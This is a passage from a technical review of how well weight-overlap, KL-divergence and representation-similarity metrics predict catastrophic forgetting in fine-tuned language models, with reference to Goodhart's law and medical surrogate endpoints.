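The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed, but the representations moved during training. It assumes that no two new facts share an answer and that no new fact has the same answer as the old one. The experiments broke these last two assumptions by reusing the same countries.

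### Weak memories are more vulnerable

The margin in the formula implies that the same overlap should do more damage to facts the model knows less firmly. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern in a separate experiment with real facts. Accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had answered correctly under every version of the prompt, and by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly under only some. Two larger models showed similar differences. Accuracy fell little on facts the model had never given as its first answer, but it had started at only about 15 to 17 percent.

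Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied the same interaction in artificial data, where they knew the true features. A network compressed these features into a small number of dimensions, so many had to share directions. In two versions of the experiment, it had to fit 50 features into nine or five dimensions. The researchers measured two quantities for each feature i, using the vector wᵢ that the network produced when only that feature was active:

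- Strength is the length of wᵢ.
- Superposition is the sum of the squared projections of all the other features' vectors onto the direction of wᵢ.

They then fitted equations for how a feature's strength changed over time. Weak features with high superposition lost the most strength. For strong features, superposition made little difference, and the fitted effect was slightly positive in places. New features were also more fragile than those the network had first seen much earlier.

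Average overlap between two tasks can therefore be a poor predictor of forgetting if it ignores how strongly the model represents the old features. A task with a few weak, crowded features could be forgotten more than one with many strong features and greater overall overlap.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not set each feature's strength independently. They measured forgetting by the loss of vector length rather than accuracy, and a shorter vector can still lead to the right answer. They also replayed old examples to the network throughout. The fitted coefficients varied between runs, although the signs of the main effects were stable. The test by Kaplan and colleagues has a similar limitation, since firmly and loosely known facts may differ in other ways.

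### Raising overlap while holding update size fixed

In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the overlap of an update without changing its size. They measured overlap with the principal subspaces of the pretrained weights, which contain the input and output directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. These directions stand in for what the model learned in pretraining, so the metric doesn't compare the update with the update from any particular earlier task.

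The researchers took an update from step 150 of training Qwen3-8B with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO and split each layer's update into a part that overlapped with the principal subspaces and a part that did not. They multiplied the overlapping part by a chosen factor, then rescaled the whole update to its original length.

For example, an update with an overlapping part of length 1 and a perpendicular part of length 3 has a total length of 3.16. Doubling the overlapping part and rescaling the update to its original total length gives parts of length 1.75 and 2.63. The proportion of overlap increases, but the perpendicular part shrinks, and that part may contain much of what the model has learned.

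Accuracy was 56.89 percent with the original update. It fell step by step as the researchers increased the overlapping part, and rose when they removed it. Adding a size-matched component in a random subspace lowered accuracy much less, so the fall probably did not come only from shrinking the rest of the update. The trend was the same for other combinations of model, task and training step.

Because the size of each layer's update was fixed, the results can't be explained by larger updates both overlapping more and causing more damage. The intervention also changed the geometry of a finished update, whereas Kaplan and colleagues changed the training data. It therefore gives more direct evidence that an update's direction affects performance, at least near the updates tested.

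However, the researchers measured accuracy on ToolAlpaca, a test of choosing the right software function and arguments. They were training the model on this task, so a drop in accuracy doesn't measure forgetting of an earlier one. The modified update may have damaged pretrained abilities that tool use requires, but the experiment didn't test those abilities separately. The test set also had only 68 examples.

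The same applies to an experiment in which Yang and colleagues restricted where updates could go throughout training. They trained GLM4-9B, another language model, on mathematics problems and tested it on others of the same kind:

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.5% |
| Only in the principal subspaces | 62.6% |
| Only in random subspaces | 66.5% |
| No restriction on direction | 72.3% |
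| Only perpendicular to the principal subspaces | 74.6% |

Training in random subspaces left accuracy unchanged, while training in the principal subspaces lowered it, which a failure to learn would not explain on its own. But the table again shows performance on the task being trained, so it supports a link between overlap and harmful updates without measuring forgetting of earlier tasks.

Yang and colleagues built on these results with GCPO, a training method that makes every update perpendicular to the principal subspaces. They did test it for forgetting, by training models on mathematics and evaluating them on programming and tool use. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO lowered the programming score by 8.9 points and the tool-use score by 5.8, while GCPO raised them by 4.0 and 1.0.

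Much of this improvement came from low-rank updates, since GRPO with ordinary LoRA adapters also raised both scores, by 1.1 and 0.2 points. On tool use, GCPO's advantage over LoRA was 0.9 points, less than the value of one example in a 68-example test. The comparison is also between complete training methods rather than controlled amounts of overlap. Applying the fixed-size intervention to an update from mathematics training and then testing programming and tool use would measure the effect of overlap on forgetting more directly.

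## Output change against weight geometry in language models

The metrics discussed so far describe a network's weights, gradients or features. An alternative proxy uses only the outputs, comparing the original and trained models' output probabilities on the same inputs, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than several measures of weight change did. They calculated it on inputs from the new task, so they needed no data from the old ones. Later experiments found a weaker relationship, and penalising KL divergence during training has often failed to prevent forgetting.

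### KL divergence between two models

If the original model gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), the forward KL for one input is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log( π₀(y) / π(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Reverse KL swaps the two models. Both are zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Forward KL is then 0.23 and reverse KL is 0.31. Forward KL is large when the trained model abandons answers that the original favoured, and reverse KL is large when it adopts answers that the original considered unlikely.

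### The predictors in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed example answers, while reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, even without a KL penalty.

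To compare predictors of forgetting, the researchers used a much smaller network. It first learned from 500 MNIST digits and 500 Fashion MNIST clothing images, then trained further on digits alone. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. The researchers varied the training method, learning rate and length of training, which gave about 500 results per method, and measured forgetting on the clothing images.

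| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Sparsity or rank of the weight change | No value given |

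Each R² is the share of the variance in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve explains. An R² of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between actual forgetting and the fitted curve, so the weight measures did partly predict forgetting. In the language models, the same kind of fit for forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variance partly to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

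The L1 and spectral norms in the table measure the size of the update. The Fisher-weighted norm gives more weight to changes that strongly affect the model's outputs on old inputs, so it is closer to the curvature term in the second-order expansion. The table is therefore evidence against update size as a predictor, but it does not test principal angles, because none of its weight measures is an angle between tasks. In a separate analysis, the researchers compared the direction of each training step with the gradient of the loss on the clothing pictures. Steps that changed KL more also tended to point more towards higher loss on the old task, so a geometric measure agreed with KL in this case.

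The researchers also offer an explanation for reinforcement learning's low KL. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original network gives "zero" a probability of 0.3, "four" 0.5 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. Discarding the odd digits, which are wrong answers, and rescaling the others gives 0.375 and 0.625. This is the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original, with a reverse KL of 0.22. Supervised training on labels of "zero" for every even digit would instead push the reverse KL to 1.20. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest accurate distribution the model can represent.

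The researchers tested this explanation by training a small network on supervised labels drawn from the closest accurate distribution. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because they lowered KL deliberately and forgetting fell too, but they showed this only in the small network.

### Sparse updates and number format

Sparsity had looked like a promising geometric explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. If two tasks each change few weights, they should rarely change the same ones.

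Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own experiments to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only two to three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If an optimiser tries to change the weight by 0.00001, as it often does in reinforcement learning, rounding restores the old value and the weight appears untouched.

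Repeating the training in float32, which represents numbers with much finer spacing, eliminated the sparsity without changing performance. The rank of the updates did not distinguish the methods either, because every method produced full-rank updates. A sparse update can therefore reflect the number format rather than how the model learns, so researchers comparing the geometry of two methods should check that the result holds in a different format.

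### Later tests of the correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but KL explained less of the forgetting. They trained two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They used GRPO and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the original model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's answers. Across the 18 results, the correlation between forward KL and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52, or an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit.

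Part of this correlation comes from the contrast between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, since GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every setting. The rank correlation is 0.54 over all 18 results but 0.36 over the 12 supervised ones. In four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the model with the higher KL forgot less. KL values were also hard to compare across tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on average, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 after training on its own MMLU answers and lost 14.0 points. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the researchers estimated each KL from 100 examples.

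Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested KL in models that learned new facts from documents. One collection, KUP, contains invented news, and the other, BioASQ, contains biomedical text. They compared KL on the training data with forgetting on two benchmarks:

| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting on IFEval | Correlation with forgetting on MATH |
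|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four BioASQ correlations are negative, but each comes from only six points. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to 0.47. Training on BioASQ also generally caused less forgetting than training on KUP, so there was less variation for KL to predict. These results do not confirm the relationship or establish the opposite one.

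Whether KL tracks forgetting may also depend on the training method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and combine them according to their rewards. KL rose and accuracy on the old task fell during training with evolution strategies, but under GRPO, old-task accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of KL values.

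### Why new-task inputs can miss old-task damage

KL divergence measured on new-task inputs does not depend on the old task. Suppose a model answers yes or no by adding up weighted features into a score s, and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On an old input vector of length 1, whose correct answer is "no", the score is −1. The model then learns one of two new tasks, each with a single input vector of length 1 and a starting score of 0. Training on either task moves the weights along that task's input until its score reaches 2.

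| Angle between new and old input | KL on the new input | Probability of "yes" on the old input, before and after | KL on the old input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.43 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0 |
| 37° | 0.43 | 0.27, 0.65 | 0.29 |

The KL on the new input is the same for both tasks, but only the second task reverses the old answer, because its input overlaps more with the old input. In the two-example linear model, forgetting was the squared size of the correction multiplied by cos²θ. KL on the new input captures the first factor and an overlap metric captures the second, so predicting forgetting requires both.

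This helps explain why KL predicted forgetting so well in the small network, where the old and new tasks were the same in every run. The share of the change that carries over to old inputs can vary between new tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that forgetting differed greatly between tasks even when the training algorithms were similar. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model lost at most 2.2 percent on its worst benchmark after standard reinforcement learning on navigation, but 25.0 to 38.9 percent after unregularised training on medical images or puzzles. They did not test whether KL predicted the difference.

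Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses KL on the old task's inputs:

fall in average reward ≤ B √(H × K / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (pieces of text), and K is the average forward KL per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a K of 0.0001 limits the fall to 0.1. A K of 0.01 limits it only to 1, which is already the largest fall possible.

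For small updates, the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the update, measured on old inputs, is approximately ½DᵀFD. Here D is the weight change, and F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs on those inputs are to weight changes in each direction. KL on old inputs is therefore closely related to the curvature term behind the geometric argument. KL on new inputs has a different Fisher matrix, and the two matrices agree only if both tasks depend on the weights in similar ways.

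### Penalising KL and measuring forgetting again

Several groups have added a KL penalty to training and then retested old abilities. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained models by GRPO with and without the penalty and found similar learning and forgetting in both cases, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. In most of these settings, GRPO caused little forgetting even without the penalty, so there was little for the penalty to reduce.

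Luo and colleagues used a harder sequence of five visual reasoning tasks. The table averages accuracy over all five:

| Qwen3-VL model | Training | Right after each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4B | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| 2B | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2B | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |

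They conclude that the penalty does not reliably improve retention, because final accuracy was higher with it in one model and lower in the other. But with the penalty, accuracy fell less after each task in both models. The smaller model's final accuracy was lower because it had learned less to begin with. This is called intransigence, and a forgetting score alone does not measure it.

Penalties have also had mixed results in supervised fine-tuning. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on KUP, its MATH score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 percent without a penalty, but only to 36.2 percent with one. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, the same penalty led to lower scores in instruction following, mathematics and programming than ordinary fine-tuning did.

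The worst result comes from Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on FinQA, a set of financial questions, with a penalty on reverse KL:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy on FinQA | Average on five older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 78.0% |
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% |

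On FinQA, the strongest penalty reduced both learning and retention. This could be a Goodhart failure, in which the model kept its outputs similar on financial questions while changing more elsewhere. But the comparison reports only accuracy, not the KL each run reached, so the penalty may not have lowered KL much. Testing the Goodhart explanation would also require knowing whether KL tracked forgetting among unpenalised FinQA runs. On science questions, the strongest penalty gave slightly better retention than the weaker ones, so the FinQA result is not a general pattern.

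Penalising KL divergence on old inputs has worked better. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) penalised changes in the model's outputs on text from its earlier training, or on text the original model had generated to resemble it. Both versions gave the least forgetting of the methods compared, but ordinary training on the same text was only slightly worse. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) found that a KL penalty during mathematics training did not match the full benefit of mixing in some earlier training data, although weaker penalties gave higher programming accuracy.

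### Constraining the weights instead

Constraining weight changes has reduced forgetting in some settings where KL penalties did poorly. Chavan and colleagues propose Subspace Tuning, which, like GCPO, keeps updates out of the principal subspaces of the pretrained weights. It protects the strongest 99 percent of each matrix's directions. Averaged over four subjects, Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 75.7 percent on the new tasks and 79.6 percent on older abilities, compared with the original model's 81.0 percent on older abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.8 percent on the new tasks and 37.6 percent on older abilities.

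The method has to constrain the optimiser's final step. In a small test with Adam, projecting only the gradient left 69 percent of the weight change in protected directions, while projecting the final step left none. Hu, Yu and colleagues had studied the same problem with gradient projection. The method also confines every update to a small subspace, which might reduce forgetting regardless of which directions it leaves free. A comparison with an equally small random subspace would show how much the choice of directions matters.

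Luo and colleagues ran a control of this kind for their own method, which penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With the 4B model, final accuracy was 67.3 percent, compared with 56.2 percent when they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights. The choice of weights therefore mattered. The form of the penalty also mattered, because a squared penalty on the same selected weights gave only 57.4 percent.

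*MixSD* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the direction of an update matters. It measures how strongly an update concentrates on the weights that the original model's outputs are sensitive to. This concentration correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the size of the update predicted forgetting much more weakly. The measure resembles the alignment factor in Peng and colleagues' formula.

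Controlling weight changes can also limit output changes. Subspace Tuning reduced KL divergence from the original model by a factor of two to four on WikiText-2, a collection of general text unrelated to the new tasks. Luo et al.'s method produced much lower KL on earlier tasks than GSPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm without a KL penalty. Neither method used old-task data during training, but measuring the reduction in KL required inputs from outside the new task.

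## What the cases share and how a mismatch is detected

The table compares ten uses of a proxy for forgetting or a related loss of ability. "Observed" means researchers only measured the proxy and did not use it to choose or train models.

| Proxy | Target | Use of the proxy | Result | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation overlap (Ashley and colleagues) | Retention and relearning | Observed | Ranked the optimisers differently from the target | None |
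| Angle between two inputs (linear model) | Error on the old task | Observed | Same angle with no forgetting or a great deal | None |
| Smallest principal angle (Steele) | Accuracy lost on earlier tasks | Observed | Opposite signs on synthetic and real tasks | None |
| Size of the kernel coupling (Hidekel and Raviv) | Change in old outputs | Observed | Strong on Split-MNIST, uncertain on Split-CIFAR-10 | None |
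| Similarity of new names to old ones (Kaplan and colleagues) | Accuracy on known facts | Varied through the training data | Forgetting rose with similarity | None |
| CKA with the original model (Xia) | Zero-shot retention | Observed, then used for selection | Ranked runs well and beat a random choice | None |
| Size of the change in attention entropy (Xia) | Zero-shot retention | Used for selection | Did worse than a random choice on one dataset | None |
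| Overlap between adapters' output directions (Heidari and colleagues) | Final accuracy | Optimised | Small gains and losses | Unknown, because overlap was not reported |
| CKA between layers (Davari, Horoi and colleagues) | Accuracy | Optimised | CKA changed greatly, accuracy hardly at all | Causal |
| KL divergence on the new task (Shenfeld, Chavan and their colleagues) | Older abilities | Observed, then optimised | Strong in a small network, but the strongest penalty did harm on financial questions | Possibly extremal or causal |

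Activation overlap, Steele's angle and attention entropy did not track forgetting consistently to begin with, so optimisation had no relationship to break and "Goodhart failure" is the wrong name for these cases. KL divergence comes closest to a Goodhart failure, but the evidence that it tracked forgetting comes from different models and tasks than the evidence that penalising it did harm. The experiment that trained CKA directly did not measure forgetting.

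Most of these proxies measure one cause of forgetting and omit others, such as the length of the update, the curvature of the old loss or the labels of the new task. Such a proxy works while the omitted causes stay constant or change along with it. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the old facts and the number of new facts the same, forgetting followed similarity. The expected relationship did not appear in Steele's task pairs, which may also have differed in difficulty. Testing a proxy therefore requires varying the causes it omits.

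### Tests on runs that already exist

The weakest test of a proxy is to fix the sign of the relationship in advance. Xia's attention entropy failed this test because its average correlation of 0.86 with retention depended on choosing the sign afterwards. When the sign is ignored, even a proxy that ranks four runs at random has an average Spearman correlation of 0.5. Xia's groups had four learning rates each, so 0.5 is a fairer baseline for the 0.86 than zero.

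Comparing runs across groups as well as within them is a stricter test of a metric. Within groups, larger relative changes in CLIP's weights consistently went with lower retention, but this relationship could fail across training methods. On satellite images, training only CLIP's last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole encoder at a lower rate, but retention was 83.8 percent after training the last block and 22.3 percent after training the whole encoder.

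Holding out tasks and configurations tests whether a relationship extends beyond the data that suggested it. CKA passed this test on two datasets that Xia added after fixing the analysis. It also predicted retention on two further benchmarks, with correlations of 0.93 for pictures of food and 0.89 for ImageNet-R. KL divergence did less well. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the R² of 0.96 from *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, but that figure comes from a small network. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why the link exists or whether it holds in the largest models.

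Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole configurations, with all their seeds kept together. If results from the three seeds of each task pair correlate at 0.9, 30 runs on ten pairs give about as much information as 11 independent runs. Hidekel and Raviv's correlation on Split-CIFAR-10 has p = 0.053 if all 30 runs are treated as independent, but p would be about 0.3 if only the ten pairs are.

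Selection regret is the retention of the best available run minus the retention of the run that the proxy ranks first. The runs should all have learned the new task about equally well, since otherwise the run with the best retention could be one that learned nothing. Regret can be large even when the correlation is high, as it was when Xia chose runs by weight change. In a more extreme example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms with a proxy that had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm with the best proxy value scored 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm scored 56,539.

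### The regret that noise alone causes

Some regret is unavoidable in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, where Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy M as the target G plus noise. Suppose that the target and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. They then contribute equally to the proxy, so on average half of any score comes from each:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = m/2

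A model that scores 3 has an expected target value of 1.5.

This also gives an expected selection regret. Suppose someone trains 20 models whose retention has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the 20 will be about 19 points above the mean, but the model with the best proxy score will be only about 13 points above it. The expected regret is about 5.5 points, even though the proxy is unbiased and nobody has trained a model to improve its proxy score.

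To apply this calculation to overlap, researchers would first have to use unselected runs to convert overlap into the same units as retention. They would also have to estimate the noise and check that it is independent of retention. Independence is doubtful, because a longer update lowers retention and also makes overlap underestimate the damage.

### Tests that change the proxy

Stronger evidence comes from deliberately changing the proxy while holding the size of the update fixed. If the size can vary, a penalty may reduce forgetting just by shrinking the updates. Near a minimum of the old loss, shortening every update by 20 percent would reduce forgetting by 36 percent without changing any angle. The fixed-size experiment by Yang, Xu and colleagues supports overlap as a proxy, but only for accuracy on the task being trained.

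The most direct test for a Goodhart failure is to train against the proxy and measure the target again. This requires measuring how much the proxy changed, how well the model learned the new task and how much it forgot. Heidari and colleagues reported only final accuracy when they removed their penalty, and in Steele's comparison the penalty hardly changed the angle.

Hidekel and Raviv ran a more informative version. They used the neural tangent kernel to find the directions in which the outputs on old inputs were most vulnerable to change, and penalised movement in those directions. The table shows results on Split-MNIST with one output layer for all tasks. The LwF method penalises changes to all the outputs.

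| Method | Movement in vulnerable directions | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 305.1 | 99.6 | 19.7% |
| EWC | 262.5 | 99.5 | 19.8% |
| LwF | 161.4 | 23.9 | 80.3% |
| Penalty on vulnerable directions | 2.0 | 11.3 | 77.9% |

The proxy passed, because training against it greatly reduced forgetting. But the benefit shrank when movement was pushed very low. Compared with LwF, the targeted penalty cut movement about eightyfold but only halved forgetting, and final accuracy was slightly lower. The result also depended on the setting. On Split-CIFAR-10 with a separate output layer for each task, EWC had only 1.2 points of forgetting, while the best version of the targeted penalty had 7.0. The penalty also needs a sample of old inputs, which many users of a proxy do not have.

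EWC's failure with a shared output layer shows why the target has to be measured. EWC's estimates of each weight's importance had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the weight's influence on the vulnerable directions, so it appeared to protect the right weights. But in a two-task test, it roughly halved the squared movement both inside and outside those directions, so it did not protect them selectively.

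For example, suppose an old output is the sum of two weights, so both are equally important. Changing the weights by (1, 1) shifts the output by 2, while changing them by (1, −1) leaves it the same. EWC penalises both changes equally, because it adds up a separate penalty for each weight.

Searching for a counterexample is the strictest test, because a single one refutes a guarantee. Heidari and colleagues presented two orthogonal adapters that still interfered, which refuted the idea that zero overlap between adapters protects old answers. *Learning Attentional Mixture of LoRAs for Language Model Continual Learning* (2024) had already made the same argument algebraically.

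*SeqLoRA* (2026) proves that in a linear model with orthogonal updates, the remaining forgetting depends only on the old inputs' variation outside the directions the old adapter learned.

A counterexample does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. Researchers could look for realistic counterexamples by training an update to raise the loss on old tasks as much as possible while keeping overlap below a chosen limit.

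### Drop height

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much of the target an agent loses by optimising a proxy too hard. They scale the target G so that the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1, and train agents at optimisation pressures λ from 0 to 1. The normalised drop height is

drop height = (highest G at any λ) − (G at λ = 1)

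If the target rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.6, the drop height is 0.2. The target dropped this way in 19.3 percent of the experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems.

For forgetting, the pressure could be the strength of an orthogonality penalty. The target should include accuracy on the new task, because a model that learns nothing would do well on the forgetting score alone. Researchers would also need to test several strengths, including zero, and check that the target first improves and then falls as the penalty increases.

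The KL experiment by Chavan and colleagues shows why that check matters. On their financial questions, the formula gives a drop height of 0.17 if the original model's average on older abilities is set to 1. But retention was lower at every penalty strength than without a penalty, so there was no improvement for further optimisation to reverse.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward can fall. It prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and its proof assumes that both rewards are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Forgetting is not linear in a network's weights, so the guarantee does not apply to it. If data from old tasks are available,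 testing on those tasks is a simpler way to choose the penalty strength.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The noise calculation above assumed normal errors, under which a high proxy score still predicts a higher target, though by less than the score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can change if the errors follow a power law, which makes very large errors much more common. If the target is also bounded, the proxy and the target become negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates. The most extreme scores are then due to error, and selecting more strictly on the proxy lowers the expected target.

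They derive a rough limit on selection for the heavy-tailed case. If the overall correlation is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

For ρ = 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent. For CKA's correlation of 0.96 in the CLIP runs, it would be about 29 percent, or 14 of 48 runs. If the errors were normally distributed, the same correlation would remain useful down to roughly the top 0.3 percent. The CKA figures are only illustrative, because the formulas use ordinary correlations and Xia reported rank correlations.

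The theorem does not apply directly to most proxies for forgetting. Retention, CKA and average squared cosines are bounded, so the errors cannot have a power-law tail. KL divergence can be arbitrarily large, but models are selected for low KL, which cannot fall below zero. The theorem also assumes that the error is independent of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct cases without this independence in which optimising the proxy makes the target arbitrarily bad.

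Applying the result would require an unbounded proxy, such as the negative logarithm of overlap, and more than a few dozen runs to estimate how common extreme errors are. But researchers can easily recompute the correlation using only the half or quarter of runs with the best proxy scores. A negative correlation would be a warning against selecting more strongly on the proxy.

### Sensitivity and specificity

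*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested CKA and similar measures against two requirements. A measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that do not.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last-layer features of BERT, a language model from Google, starting with those of least variance. They compared the resulting change in CKA with the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The change did not exceed this baseline until they had deleted 97 percent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50.

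An older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, did better. It rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It exceeded its baseline when probe accuracy had fallen to 70 percent. A third measure, PWCCA, detected the change at 75 percent but was not specific. It gave the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds a lower similarity score than it gave the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

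Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. Collect networks that differ in some respect, such as seed or layer.
2. Take the most accurate one as the reference.
3. Measure each network's distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy.
4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

When the networks differed in seed and layer, CKA had correlations of about 0.9 with probe accuracy on language tasks. When they differed only in their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 with accuracy on two sets of unusual test sentences. A high correlation therefore applies only to the kind of variation the researchers included.

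For overlap, the baseline would come from training the new task several times with different seeds. If the seed alone changes the overlap score by 0.05, a difference of 0.03 between two methods means little. To test sensitivity, researchers could gradually lengthen an update without changing its direction and record how much accuracy the old task loses before the metric exceeds the baseline. A principal angle would fail this test because it does not depend on the update's length. Ding and colleagues use the absolute difference in accuracy, but this test should count only losses, because an update that improves the old task is not forgetting.

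### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict criterion that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome.

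A study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, states the criterion as four conditions. They translate to an orthogonality penalty as follows:

| Condition in medicine | Condition for overlap |
|---|---|
| The treatment improves the true outcome | The penalty reduces forgetting |
| The treatment improves the surrogate | The penalty reduces overlap |
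| The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | Overlap and forgetting are correlated |
| After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect on the outcome | Among runs with equal overlap, the penalty makes no difference to forgetting |

*Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested the fourth condition in a cancer trial by grouping patients according to whether their treatment had failed or they had died within two or three years. Within each group, the treatment had no significant effect on five-year survival, so the condition counted as satisfied. But a nonsignificant result can mean the groups were too small to detect an effect.

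Steele's comparison did not establish even the first two conditions, since neither forgetting nor the angle changed much. The linear model with two examples violates the fourth condition, because a perpendicular step avoids the forgetting that ordinary training causes, even though the overlap between the tasks is the same in both cases. Attention entropy fails in the same way. On satellite images, full training and LoRA changed it by almost the same amount but led to very different retention.

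A proxy that fails Prentice's criterion can still be useful. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Later methods measure the strength of a surrogate instead. Weir and Taylor distinguish patient-level association, between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients, from trial-level association, between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome across trials. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against relying on patient-level association alone, especially when it comes from one trial.

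In continual learning, each task sequence could serve as a trial. Researchers would measure how much a penalty changes overlap and forgetting in each sequence, then test whether larger reductions in overlap go with larger reductions in forgetting. They could also estimate the smallest reduction in overlap that reliably predicts any reduction in forgetting, which medical statisticians call the surrogate threshold effect.

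### A protocol for a benchmark

A benchmark designer who has data for the old tasks could combine these tests as follows:

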